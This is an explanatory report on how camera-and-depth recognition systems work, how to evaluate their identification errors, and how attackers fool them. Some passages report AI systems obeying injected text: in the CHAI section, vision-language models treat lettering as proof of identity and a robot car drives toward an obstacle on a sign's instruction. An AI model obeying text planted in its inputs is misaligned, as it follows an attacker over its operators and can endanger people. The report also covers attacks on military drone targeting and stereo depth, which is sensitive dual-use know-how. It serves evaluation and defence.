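# Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Sensor Recognition Systems and the Evidence Needed to Trust Their Identifications

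## How cameras and depth sensors work together to recognize things

A multi-sensor recognition system identifies what is in front of it by combining data from an ordinary camera and a sensor that measures distance. Many phones check their owner's face this way, and driverless cars use the same approach to detect obstacles. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu Apollo among the developers whose vehicles combine several sensors, typically cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers pair the two kinds of sensor because the sensors measure different things and fail under different conditions.

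An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a recognition system err, such as a printed sticker, an oddly shaped traffic cone or a burst of laser light. How it works depends on how each sensor produces its reading and where the system combines the readings.

In a hypothetical system, two cameras on a mast watch a road, and software has to pick out a particular model of tanker truck from other traffic. One camera's color image shows the truck's appearance, and the two images together give its distance and shape.

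### What a camera contributes and what depth adds

During an exposure, each point on a digital camera's sensor collects light through a red, green or blue filter, and a processor turns the result into a color image. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, such images are rich in color, texture and outlines but do not directly record distance. An image of the tanker shows its paint, lettering, lamps and the edges of its body. The image changes with the lighting, and glare, motion blur or an object in the way can spoil it.

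Because a camera image doesn't record distance, a large object far away and a small one close by can produce exactly the same picture (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). A life-size poster of a tanker, photographed straight on, can fill much the same pixels as the tanker.

A depth sensor can distinguish a truck from a poster of one because the poster is flat. The sensor usually outputs a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a color, or a point cloud, a set of 3D points. Face recognition relies on the same contrast between flat and three-dimensional objects. In *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022) rate depth cameras as good at exposing printed photographs and replayed videos, which lack the relief of a face, but poor at exposing 3D masks, which have it. Depth data provides evidence of little besides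 shape, so two trucks with identical bodies and different markings give nearly identical depth maps, and only the camera can tell them apart.

### Stereo: distance from two images

If you look at a finger in front of your face with one eye and then the other, it appears to shift sideways against the background, and the shift is larger the closer the finger is. A stereo camera measures this kind of shift. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and records how far apart the two positions are in pixels, which is called the disparity.

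Searching the whole right-hand image for the match to each left-hand pixel would be slow. Engineers therefore calibrate the two cameras and warp the images to look as if they came from perfectly parallel cameras. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the match for any left-hand pixel then lies on the same row of the right-hand image, so the software searches only that row.

Converting the shift into a distance takes only similar triangles. Suppose a point lies at depth Z and at a sideways distance X from the left camera's line of sight. It lands f × X / Z pixels from the center of the left image. The right camera sits a distance B further along, so there the point lands at f × (X − B) / Z. Subtract the second from the first and X drops out, which leaves a disparity d of f × B / Z. Turned round, this is the stereo formula:

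Z = f × B / d

Z is the depth, measured along the direction the cameras point. The focal length f, in pixels, expresses how strongly the lens magnifies. B is the baseline, the distance between the two camera centers, and d is the disparity in pixels. If B is in meters, Z is also in meters.

*UE5-Forest* (2026), a set of simulated stereo images for drones that work among trees, uses a virtual camera with a realistic focal length of 1,400 pixels and baseline of 6.3 centimeters. An object 2 meters away has a disparity of 44.1 pixels, and a one-pixel matching error changes its estimated depth by about 5 centimeters. For a tanker 40 meters away, the disparity is only 2.2 pixels, and a one-pixel error would put the truck at roughly 28 or 73 meters. Depth error grows with the square of the distance, so a road-watching system needs a wider baseline. With the cameras half a meter apart, a one-pixel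 error at 40 meters changes the estimated depth by a little over 2 meters. However, as Gammelli and colleagues note, placing the cameras further apart leaves more points visible to only one of them.

Stereo depth estimates depend on matching the same point correctly in both images. The formula gives a distance even when the match is wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from that distance alone. A blank wall has no detail to match, a repeated pattern such as a fence offers several candidates that look equally good, and a point hidden from one camera has no match. To complete a depth map, stereo software has to fill these gaps using assumptions about how surfaces usually continue, so part of the map may be inferred.

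*Event-based Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024) warns against treating depth and disparity as the same thing, as many writers do. The difference matters when an attack's effect is reported in pixels of disparity, because a five-pixel error barely changes the estimated distance to an object at arm's length but greatly changes the distance to a truck down the road.

### Sensors that send out their own light

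Stereo works with whatever light the scene provides. An active depth sensor supplies its own, usually infrared.

A structured-light sensor replaces one of the two stereo cameras with a projector. The projector casts a known pattern onto the scene, and a camera mounted to one side records how the surfaces distort it. The pattern appears shifted where a surface is closer. Because the software has a record of where each part of the pattern left the projector, it can triangulate distance much as it would with two cameras. Microsoft's original Kinect used this method with a speckle pattern. Gammelli and colleagues put the useful range of such sensors at about 0.5 to 4 meters, which is enough for scanning a face or a tabletop but too short for use on the road.

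Active stereo, a closely related method, uses two cameras and a projector that adds texture to blank surfaces so that the software can match points between the two images. The software does not need to decode the projected pattern.

Time-of-flight sensors and LiDAR measure distance by timing light instead of triangulating. The sensor sends out a pulse and measures how long it takes to bounce off a surface and return. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by that time and divided by two, because the light travels there and back. For the tanker at 40 meters, the round trip takes about 267 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the reading by 15 centimeters. A time-of-flight camera measures distance at many pixels at once. Some models time pulses, while others send out light that brightens and dims in a regular cycle and measure how far the returning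 cycle lags behind.

A LiDAR sends out beams in known directions. Each return gives a range and a direction, which locate one point in space, and many returns make up the point cloud. The beams spread apart with distance, so only a handful may hit a distant vehicle. *SARFusion* (2026), which presents a detector for driverless cars, lists sparse points at long range and limited information about appearance among LiDAR's weaknesses, and uncertain depth as the corresponding weakness of cameras.

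The failures in the following table, which *Physical AI* describes, happen without any attacker.

| Sensor | How it obtains distance | Own light? | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo pair | Shift between two images | No | Blank, repetitive or hidden surfaces |
| Active stereo | Shift between two images, with projected texture | Yes | Strong ambient light, limited projector range, transparent or mirror-like surfaces |
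| Structured light | Distortion of a known pattern | Yes | As for active stereo |
| Time-of-flight camera, LiDAR | Return time of light | Yes | Surfaces that return little light, strong ambient light, light that arrives by a detour, bad weather |

### Where the data come together

Before a system can combine camera and depth data, it has to match each depth reading to the right pixel. This requires accurate clocks and calibration of the sensors' relative positions. If a truck travels at 20 meters per second and the depth reading lags the image by a twentieth of a second, the truck's position differs by a meter between the two, and the software assigns some of the truck's color to the road behind it.

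Combining data from several sensors into one result is called sensor fusion, and it can happen at three stages.

The earliest stage at which camera and depth data can be combined is the raw data. In the simplest version, software lays the depth map over the color image so that every pixel has three color values and a distance, and a single recognition model takes all four values as input. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, also places PointPainting at this stage. PointPainting first labels the pixels of the camera image (car, road, pedestrian), then attaches the label scores to the LiDAR points that fall on the same spots.

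Systems can also fuse learned features. A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current recognition systems, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers in the middle layers encode features, which are patterns such as edges, wheels or surfaces that the network learns from training examples. BEVFusion, for instance, runs camera and LiDAR data through separate networks, places both sets of features on a shared overhead map, and uses further layers to detect objects in the merged map. According to *DepthFusion* (2025), which proposes a detector of this kind, feature-level fusion has gradually become mainstream.

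The last option is to give each sensor its own detector, then compare and combine the detectors' final decisions. CLOCs, for example, draws 2D boxes around objects in the image and 3D boxes around objects in the point cloud, then combines them into more accurate 3D boxes. In this approach, the results can be combined by another neural network or by hand-written rules. Cao and colleagues note that rules are easier to inspect and debug, and that engineers can build safety requirements into them.

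For the tanker, decision-level (late) fusion might mean that an image detector reports the right markings, a shape detector reports a cylinder of the right length, and a rule requires both. The system keeps running if one sensor drops out, provided the rule allows for it. But it discards most of the detail that could link a particular marking to a particular bump on the body, which is why *DecoratingFusion* (2025) describes late fusion as reliable but often weak in performance. Feature-level fusion keeps more of that detail but is more sensitive to a missing sensor or a misalignment.

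Papers do not always agree on which label applies. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* classifies a detector called Frustum PointNet as early fusion, while *DecoratingFusion* lists it under late fusion. The detector finds objects in the camera image first and then examines only the LiDAR points that line up with each one, so both labels are partly justified. Anyone assessing a system learns more by asking exactly what data one sensor's software passes to the other's than by asking which of the three labels the manufacturer uses.

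In a camera-and-stereo system, appearance and depth both come from ordinary images, so a pattern painted on a truck can affect both. For these systems, that casts doubt on the common view that sensor fusion is itself a defense because an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once.

### Four questions a system can answer

Detection means finding that an object is present and where it is. Gammelli and colleagues define an object detector's output as a list of entries, each with a box around an object, a class from a fixed set such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Classification means choosing the class. It can also be done without detection, when a model assigns one label to a whole image.

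Identification goes further and determines which person or specific type of object is in view. For the road-watching system, "vehicle" is a detection, "truck" is a classification, and "this model of tanker" is the identification it was installed to make. Verification is a narrower, one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's stored face. A camera that compares each passing face with a list of a thousand people is performing identification, and each comparison with the list has a thousand chances of a false match instead of one.

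An attack on one of these tasks may not work on another. A pattern that hides the tanker from the detector also defeats every later task, but a pattern that makes the system label it a milk truck does not affect detection. Much of the research on fused sensors concerns detection. Cao and colleagues tried to make a car miss an obstacle, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, also tried to keep objects from being detected. Their work is relevant to identification only because a system must detect an object before it can identify it.

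Face recognition systems often also check whether the face belongs to a live person. Yu and colleagues describe two ways to combine this liveness check with recognition. In a serial arrangement, the liveness check runs first, and only faces that pass go on to recognition. In a parallel arrangement, both run at once and the system merges their scores.

Each detection has a detection score, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how confident the system is. The system reports an object only when its score clears a threshold that the designers chose, so an attacker who wants to hide the tanker only has to push its score below that threshold.

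Researchers grade a detector by its mean average precision, or mAP. Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the detector finds the real objects in one class without reporting false ones, as the confidence threshold moves from strict to lenient. mAP is the mean of these scores over all classes. Because it summarizes performance across a whole test set, it can be high even when the detector misses one type of vehicle.

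### How an attacker searches for an error

Random damage to an image rarely produces a useful error. Attackers search, and the search borrows the machinery that built the model.

When engineers train a neural network, they show it an example, compute a number called the loss that measures how wrong the answer was, and work out for each of the model's internal settings whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. That set of slopes is the gradient. They nudge every setting in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. An attacker leaves the settings alone and computes the gradient for the input instead, pixel by pixel, then nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

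maximize L(m(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and m is the model. The attacker's change is δ, so m(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image. The loss L grows as that output gets further from y. The condition at the end keeps the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within the limit ε. In a common version, no color value in any pixel may change by more than ε, so that a person looking at the image notices little or nothing.

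The simplest method takes one step along the gradient, as large as the budget allows. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one and so lowers the loss for that answer. Against a detector, the attacker can optimize the detection scores directly, as Cheng and colleagues do by searching for the pattern that brings the scores closest to zero.

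A physical attacker can't edit the pixels inside a camera, so they have to change the sensor's reading from outside. One way is an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern that covers part of the scene. The pattern doesn't have to be faint and can use any color, but it changes only the area it covers. Patches are cheap and work by changing texture. As Cao and colleagues observe, a sticker changes an object's color but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR.

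A 3D object can affect both the camera and the LiDAR. The attacker starts from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and searches over small changes to its surface. A dent moves points in the LiDAR's point cloud and also alters the shading in the camera image. The search takes thousands of rounds, too many to build and photograph a new cone each time, so Cao and colleagues simulate what the two sensors would record. The simulation has to be differentiable so that the search can use gradients. Success in simulation doesn't establish that the object would fool real sensors on the street.

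Spoofing sends false signals into the sensor and needs no physical object. A time-of-flight measurement depends on when light arrives, so laser pulses timed to mimic an echo can create points where there is nothing. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driverless-car perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) say LiDAR is vulnerable to spoofing because it is an active sensor, which emits light and waits for the reflection.

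### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model to follow its gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal settings. An attacker can buy or rent the product and take its software apart, and some driving systems publish their software. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which borrows its categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual reason for testing with white-box attacks, which is that they show the worst case. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the vocabulary NIST maintains for the whole field in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

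In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Sometimes the attacker can still submit inputs, see either the confidence scores or only the final label, and try different inputs until one causes an error. In other cases the attacker can't submit inputs at all. The owner of the road-watching system, for example, is unlikely to let strangers submit test images.

The remaining option is a transfer attack. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute (the surrogate model), runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the result against the real system (the victim model), hoping both make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues single out transfer attacks as a significant risk in practice because the attacker needs no prior contact with the victim. A test of that risk has to measure success against the victim, not just the surrogate.

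The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. For image classification, Wang and colleagues compute it as the number of adversarial images that the victim model gets wrong, divided by the number tried. The meaning of the rate depends largely on the goal. The same patch can have a high success rate at hiding the tanker in a single video frame and a low one at hiding it for its whole passage along the road.

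## Defining the identification decision, its tolerable errors and the attacker

An evaluator's first job is to write down the decision the system will make. "Recognizes vehicles" is too vague to test. For the road-watching system, a usable statement names the object (one model of tanker, in any paint, full or empty), the vehicles most like it (a milk tanker of about the same length), the conditions (one stretch of road, 20 to 80 meters away, by day) and what someone does when the system flags a vehicle.

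The harm a mistake does depends on the action that follows the identification. A flag might add a line to a log, call an operator to a screen, lower a barrier across the road or, in a weapon, start an attack. A wrong line in a log wastes a few seconds, but nobody can undo a wrong attack, so error rates that are good enough for the log may be intolerable for the weapon.

The statement should also record who picks the object. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an operator in the war there normally finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds. On July 6, 2026, Russian operators instead sent a drone toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and let its software choose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. When an operator designates the target, the software only has to track the same object from frame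 to frame. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose only an area and a category, and the software made the identification, a task that a tracking test would not measure.

The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people when it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded against the wall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths did not result from a mistaken identification. Misidentification is one of several sources of harm, and an identification error rate doesn't measure the others, however low it is.

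### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a flag on a vehicle that is not of the sought type. A miss is a sought vehicle that passes without a flag. Each has its own rate:

false positive rate = false flags / all vehicles of other types

miss rate = missed vehicles / all vehicles of the sought type

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Evaluators report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. If 10 of 10,000 vehicles are the tankers being sought, a system that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every tanker.

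In systems that recognize people, the corresponding errors are called false matches and false non-matches. In a false match, the system accepts two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognize that two images show the same person. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger unlock it, while a false non-match makes the owner enter the passcode.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search through a list of N faces is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the chance that a single comparison gives a false match. If r is 1 in 100,000 and the list has 1,000 people, the chance is about 1%. Ten thousand passers-by, none of them on the list, would then set off about 100 false alarms.

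Every error rate also needs a unit. Suppose a truck stays in view for ten seconds and the camera takes 20 frames a second. If the software wrongly flagged 0.5% of frames, independently of one another, it would flag 63% of innocent trucks at least once. Errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone. For the road-watching system, the natural unit is one vehicle's whole passage, because the operator acts once per vehicle.

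Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the score threshold, and the costs determine which way to move it. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, F the cost of acting on the wrong vehicle and M the cost of letting a sought one go. Acting on the flag costs (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring it costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as missing a tanker, flags should be acted on only if they are right more than 90% of the time. Some harms shouldn't be weighed this way. Where a wrong action can kill, the evaluator may instead set a fixed limit on wrong actions, and legal duties may require one.

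### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass the cameras in a month and 10 of them are the type the system is looking for. The system detects 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,990. On average it raises 9.5 true flags and about 50 false ones, so about 16% of its flags are correct.

Both rates sound good, and the result is poor because sought tankers are so rare. The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

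odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × detection rate / false positive rate

Before any flag, the odds that a passing vehicle is a sought tanker are 10 to 9,990. A flag is strong evidence, multiplying those odds by 0.95 / 0.005, or 190, but this raises them to only about 19 to 100. On a road where one vehicle in ten was of the sought type, about 95% of the same system's flags would be correct. In a test set where half the pictures show the tanker, more than 99% would be correct. If the test conditions match those on the road, an evaluator can apply the two error rates from the test there, but not the share of correct flags, which also depends on how common the tanker is.

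An attacker could paint the real tankers, halving the detection rate, and set out 20 decoys, 80% of which the system flags as tankers. True flags would then drop to 4.75 and false flags would rise to about 66, so about 7% of flags would be correct.

For 90% of flags to be correct when there is no attacker, the system can raise only about one false flag alongside its 9.5 true ones. That requires a false positive rate near 1 in 9,500, almost 50 times lower than before. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would probably lose some detections, though the table assumes that the detection rate stays the same. Demonstrating a rate that low requires testing the system on tens of thousands of ordinary vehicles.

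| Situation | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Detection rate halved | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
| 20 decoys added | 9.5 | 66 | 13% |
| Both attacks | 4.75 | 66 | 7% |
| False positive rate of 1 in 9,500, no attack | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| False positive rate of 1 in 9,500, both attacks | 4.75 | 17 | 22% |

Even the greatly improved system falls to 22% under attack, because 16 of its 17 false flags come from decoys. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to objects built to pass as the target. The evaluator has to measure the acceptance rate for decoys separately, and that rate depends on who makes the decoys and how well.

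### Describing the attacker

A claim that a system is robust to attack means little until the evaluator has described the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources.

| Goal | Example on the road | Resulting error | What the test should count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Paint that keeps the tanker's score below the threshold | Miss | Passages with no flag |
| Create an object | A plywood tanker at the roadside | False positive | Decoys that the system flags |
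| Change identity | A milk tanker with the sought model's markings, or the reverse | False positive or miss | Passages that end with the attacker's chosen label |
| Shift position | A pattern that disturbs the stereo match | Right label, wrong place | Error in meters |

An attack that changes a vehicle's apparent position can also change how the system identifies it. The system calculates a vehicle's length by multiplying its length in the image by its distance. If an attack makes a 12-meter tanker at 40 meters appear to be 44 meters away, the calculated length grows to 13.2 meters, and a rule that checks length may reject the tanker.

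The attacker's knowledge of the model determines whether the tester runs a white-box or a black-box attack. A black-box test also needs a limit on the number and kind of queries the attacker can make. Secrecy is a weak assumption for equipment that an opponent could capture. Tom's Hardware reports that the computer modules recovered after the Zaporizhzhia attack were not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could examine the stored terrain images and the code that listed which objects the drone should attack. If an opponent could recover a unit in the same way, the test should include an attacker who has the model.

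Access covers where the attacker can make a change and what feedback they get. A tanker's driver can repaint the truck or hang a tarpaulin over it, but can't touch the mast. Somebody standing by the road can put up a decoy or shine a light into the lens. If a flag lowers a barrier, anyone can drive past in a new paint scheme and see whether it worked, so each trip amounts to one query of the system. They learn much less if the flag is only logged silently.

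An attacker's budget covers money, time, the number of attempts and how conspicuous the attacker is willing to be. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a low success rate per attempt is little protection against an attacker who can try many times. An attack can also be meant to make the defender spend more than the attacker. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of Russia's unarmed decoy drones below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At those prices, drawing an interceptor can justify the price of a decoy, whether or not the decoy protects an armed drone.

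### Printed words that change a vehicle's identity

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe their attacker in much the same terms and measure the results of the attack. They target machines that use a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. One is CloudTrack, a drone system that searches for whatever a user describes. A detector picks out candidate objects, such as cars, and the vision-language model then checks which candidate fits the description. In the experiment, the user is looking for a Santa Cruz police patrol car, and the attacker wants the drone to follow an ordinary car instead.

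This is a black-box attacker, who can't tamper with the drone or its video feed but can query the model in advance and knows the instructions the drone's designers gave it. The attack is a piece of readable text on the car. A second language model generates short phrases, then generates more based on which ones worked. An optimizer then searches over phrases and colors together for the combination that succeeds on the most images.

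The model identified a black civilian sports car as a Santa Cruz police car when the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" were added to it, and gave the lettering as the reason. It had rejected the real police cruiser in the same scene because the cruiser had no visible markings. On the images used to design the attack, the success rate was 92% against GPT-4o and 92.5% against InternVL2.5, a smaller model with published weights. On images not used to design it, the rates were 91% and 66.5%. Without any attack, GPT-4o never made the mistake, but InternVL2.5 made it about 15% of the time, so a test needs to measure the baseline error rate without an attack.

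The wording mattered much more than the colors. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 87% of the time with a well-chosen phrase in plain colors, but never with a poorly chosen phrase in optimized colors.

In a separate experiment, Burbano and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the exact view of a drone that must choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. Signs tailored to a single image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many views worked on about 73% of known images and 71% of new ones. A tester who optimizes and scores an attack on the same image therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who can't predict where the drone will be.

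The police-car images came from a driving simulator, and the researchers added the lettering digitally. They tested printed signs only on a small robot car, using signs with an instruction to drive on toward an obstacle. GPT-4o drove on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, against 4% with no sign. Printed words can therefore still work when seen through a real camera in real lighting, but a painted car seen from a real drone remains untested. Both models are well behind today's best, so the percentages don't transfer to a current system.

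CloudTrack had no depth sensor in these tests. In the road-watching system, a depth check could reject a sports car with a tanker's lettering, but not a milk tanker with the same body and the same false lettering.

### Striped trucks and dummy soldiers

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published photographs of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) traces the idea to the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917 to make German submariners misjudge a ship's course and speed. The trucks likely face Ukrainian attack drones such as the US-made Hornet, which uses AI to help find and hit vehicles far behind the front.

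Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explained to the broadcaster RFE/RL why the stripes might work. He said that a recognition model learns to associate colors, patterns and textures with a label, so a pattern missing from its training images would affect its performance. He added that designers of military systems deliberately keep recognition narrow, because a model trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. Narrow recognition reduces false positives but also makes the system easier to evade with paint.

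Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one paint job to work only briefly. The drone's developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. A truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared. Test results for such a system also become outdated quickly, since they cover only the patterns that existed at the time.

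De Cubber and Humphreys reason from how recognition models learn, and neither measures how the stripes affect recognition of a Hornet. The closest thing to supporting evidence is an older remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, about the tires that Russia laid on the wings of parked bombers. RFE/RL quotes Moore as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tires on its wings. Libertad Digital presents this as official confirmation that the tires confused Ukrainian cruise missiles, a much stronger claim than the quote supports.

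There are also reasons to expect little effect from the paint. Long-wave thermal cameras register heat from the engine, not the color of the paint, and high-contrast stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot, as Libertad Digital notes. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which expects the paint to have hardly any effect on a human operator, who might not notice it through a thermal camera. A proper test would compare how often drones lock on to striped and plain trucks at the same distances and with the same sensors. Neither army has published such figures.

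The evidence on decoys is even thinner. In November 2026, photographs showed mannequins in Russian uniform beside pickup trucks with mock machine guns, along roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says they are probably there to counter drones with machine vision, but that there are no reliable data on their effectiveness. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* says the idea that they are meant to fool AI drones is a guess by the Telegram channel that posted a twelve-second video of the positions.

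The dummies could have a purpose without any AI. In 2024, УНІАН's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* described Russian mannequins that were probably meant to draw attacks from human-controlled drones. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and so has an incentive to promote them, but he presents their effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not something he has observed.

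Ukrainians have used the same kind of trick, propping up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia to disrupt image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. Again, there is no published result.

These cases are a good source of attacks for an evaluator to try, because they show what strongly motivated people do with paint and plywood. They do not provide success rates, so the 80% acceptance of decoys in the road example is an assumption that no battlefield evidence confirms or refutes.

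### What a human check can and cannot correct

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human." Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

Some exceptions have been reported. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike, cites former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. A drone maker has also described a test near Bakhmut about two years ago, in which ten quadcopters flew without a link to an operator, under orders to destroy whatever they found. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has released video of the test, and that the reported toll of a couple of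 soldiers and one truck is based on a later inspection of the area by piloted drones. "Always" is therefore best read as describing policy, and an evaluator who relies on human confirmation as a safeguard needs records showing that it happens.

The word "authorized" also covers different procedures. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which the pilot steers the drone and selects a car on a monitor. A red flash shows that the software has locked on, and the pilot then lets go of the stick while the drone flies itself to the car. In this case, a person makes the identification before the software takes over. With the Hornet, according to RFE/RL, the operator selects an object that the AI may already have flagged, so the software can determine which objects the person considers. Striped paint would have to break the lock in the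 NPR test, but it might be enough for the paint to keep a Hornet's AI from flagging the vehicle.

Confirmation works best against false flags that a person can recognize as false. Suppose an operator in the road example reviews 60 pictures a month, approving 95% of the true flags and rejecting 90% of the false ones. In ordinary traffic, that leaves about 9 true and 5 false flags, raising the share of correct flags from 16% to 64%.

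The gain shrinks when the attacker has also designed the decoys to fool people. If the operator rejects only half of the accepted decoys, the attack described above leaves 4.5 true flags and 13 false ones, so a confirmed flag is right about a quarter of the time. The operator's error rate on ordinary mistakes doesn't predict their error rate on decoys, and the same is true of the software.

Checking the flags more carefully cannot recover a missed tanker, because the operator never sees it. Under the attack, more than 5 of the 10 tankers pass without a flag. A random spot-check of 500 unflagged vehicles would include none of the missed tankers about three times in four. To find misses, the evaluator has to send known tankers past the cameras and count how many the system flags.

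The operator also needs better information than the software had. A person who looks at the same blurred thermal image, with a box already drawn around the suspect, adds little independent evidence. In Мартищенко's *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, a speaker praises software that marks a target from a kilometer away that you might not see yourself. Such software helps find targets, but a person who can't see the target can't confirm what it is.

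Time also limits what an operator's approval can cover. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones at once, which would leave less attention for each decision. In the flight that NPR watched, the software controlled roughly the last 500 meters. An approval given at that distance covers only what the pilot could see then. If the software later locks onto another vehicle, or civilians come into view, the operator can call off the attack only with a live picture, a working link and enough time. Jamming can cut that link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for putting the software on board.

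## Testing stereo vision

A stereo camera gets both color and depth from ordinary images, so paint on a truck can change the truck's measured position as well as its label. Attacks on depth target the matching step, in which software pairs up points in the two images.

### Where matching can go wrong

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) divides the matching done by neural networks into four stages and attacks each separately.

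Matching starts with feature extraction, in which a network converts each image into numbers that describe the edges and texture around every point. The numbers for the same spot on a truck should be nearly the same in both images. An attacker can make them differ by spoiling just one camera's view, so that the true match looks like a poor one. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use physical imperfections on the camera's side instead of an object in the scene. A scratch on only one lens has no true counterpart in the other image, and ordinary wear can also cause such scratches.

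Next, the software builds a cost volume, a table with an entry for every pixel at every candidate disparity. Each entry is a matching cost, which is low where the left and right features agree. For a lone rivet on a bare tank, one disparity has a clearly lower matching cost than the rest. An attacker wants several disparities to have similar matching costs, so that the correct one is hard to identify.

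The costs are noisy, so the third stage, cost aggregation, adjusts each pixel's costs using those of its neighbors. This works because most surfaces are smooth. If all the pixels around a point fit a distance of 10 meters, a lone reading of 20 meters is probably a mistake. But aggregation can reinforce a mistake that a whole patch of neighbors shares. An attacker can also violate the smoothness assumption with a surface full of holes, where the actual depth jumps from one pixel to the next.

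The last stage outputs the disparity. A simple classical program picks the disparity with the lowest cost. Most networks turn the costs into probabilities and output the average disparity, weighted by those probabilities. If an attack splits the probability between two disparities, the output can fall between them, giving a distance that neither match supports.

### A pattern that matches in several places

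For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 meters, the depth in meters is 84 (700 × 0.12) divided by the disparity in pixels. An object 10 meters away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels.

Now cover the object with identical vertical stripes, one every 6 centimeters. At 10 meters they appear 4.2 pixels apart. If the software slides the right-hand image one stripe too far, every stripe lands on its neighbor and the match looks as good as before. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this ambiguity as:

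C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s)

C is the matching cost of pixel x at disparity d, s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and n is any whole number. With s at 4.2, the true disparity of 8.4 pixels has the same matching cost as 4.2 pixels (20 meters) and 12.6 pixels (6.7 meters). A network that gave equal probability to 8.4 and 12.6 would output their average, 10.5 pixels (8 meters), where no stripe matches.

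As the object approaches, the false distances stay in the same proportion to the true distance. At 5 meters, the disparity and the stripe spacing have both doubled, and the nearest false matches are at 10 and 3.3 meters, again twice and two-thirds of the true distance. If the system keeps choosing the same false match, the reading changes as smoothly as it would in a real approach, and a check for sudden jumps won't catch the error. The false distances do depend on the camera's baseline. With a baseline of 30 centimeters, the same stripes at 10 meters would produce nearest false matches at 12.5 and 8.3 meters.

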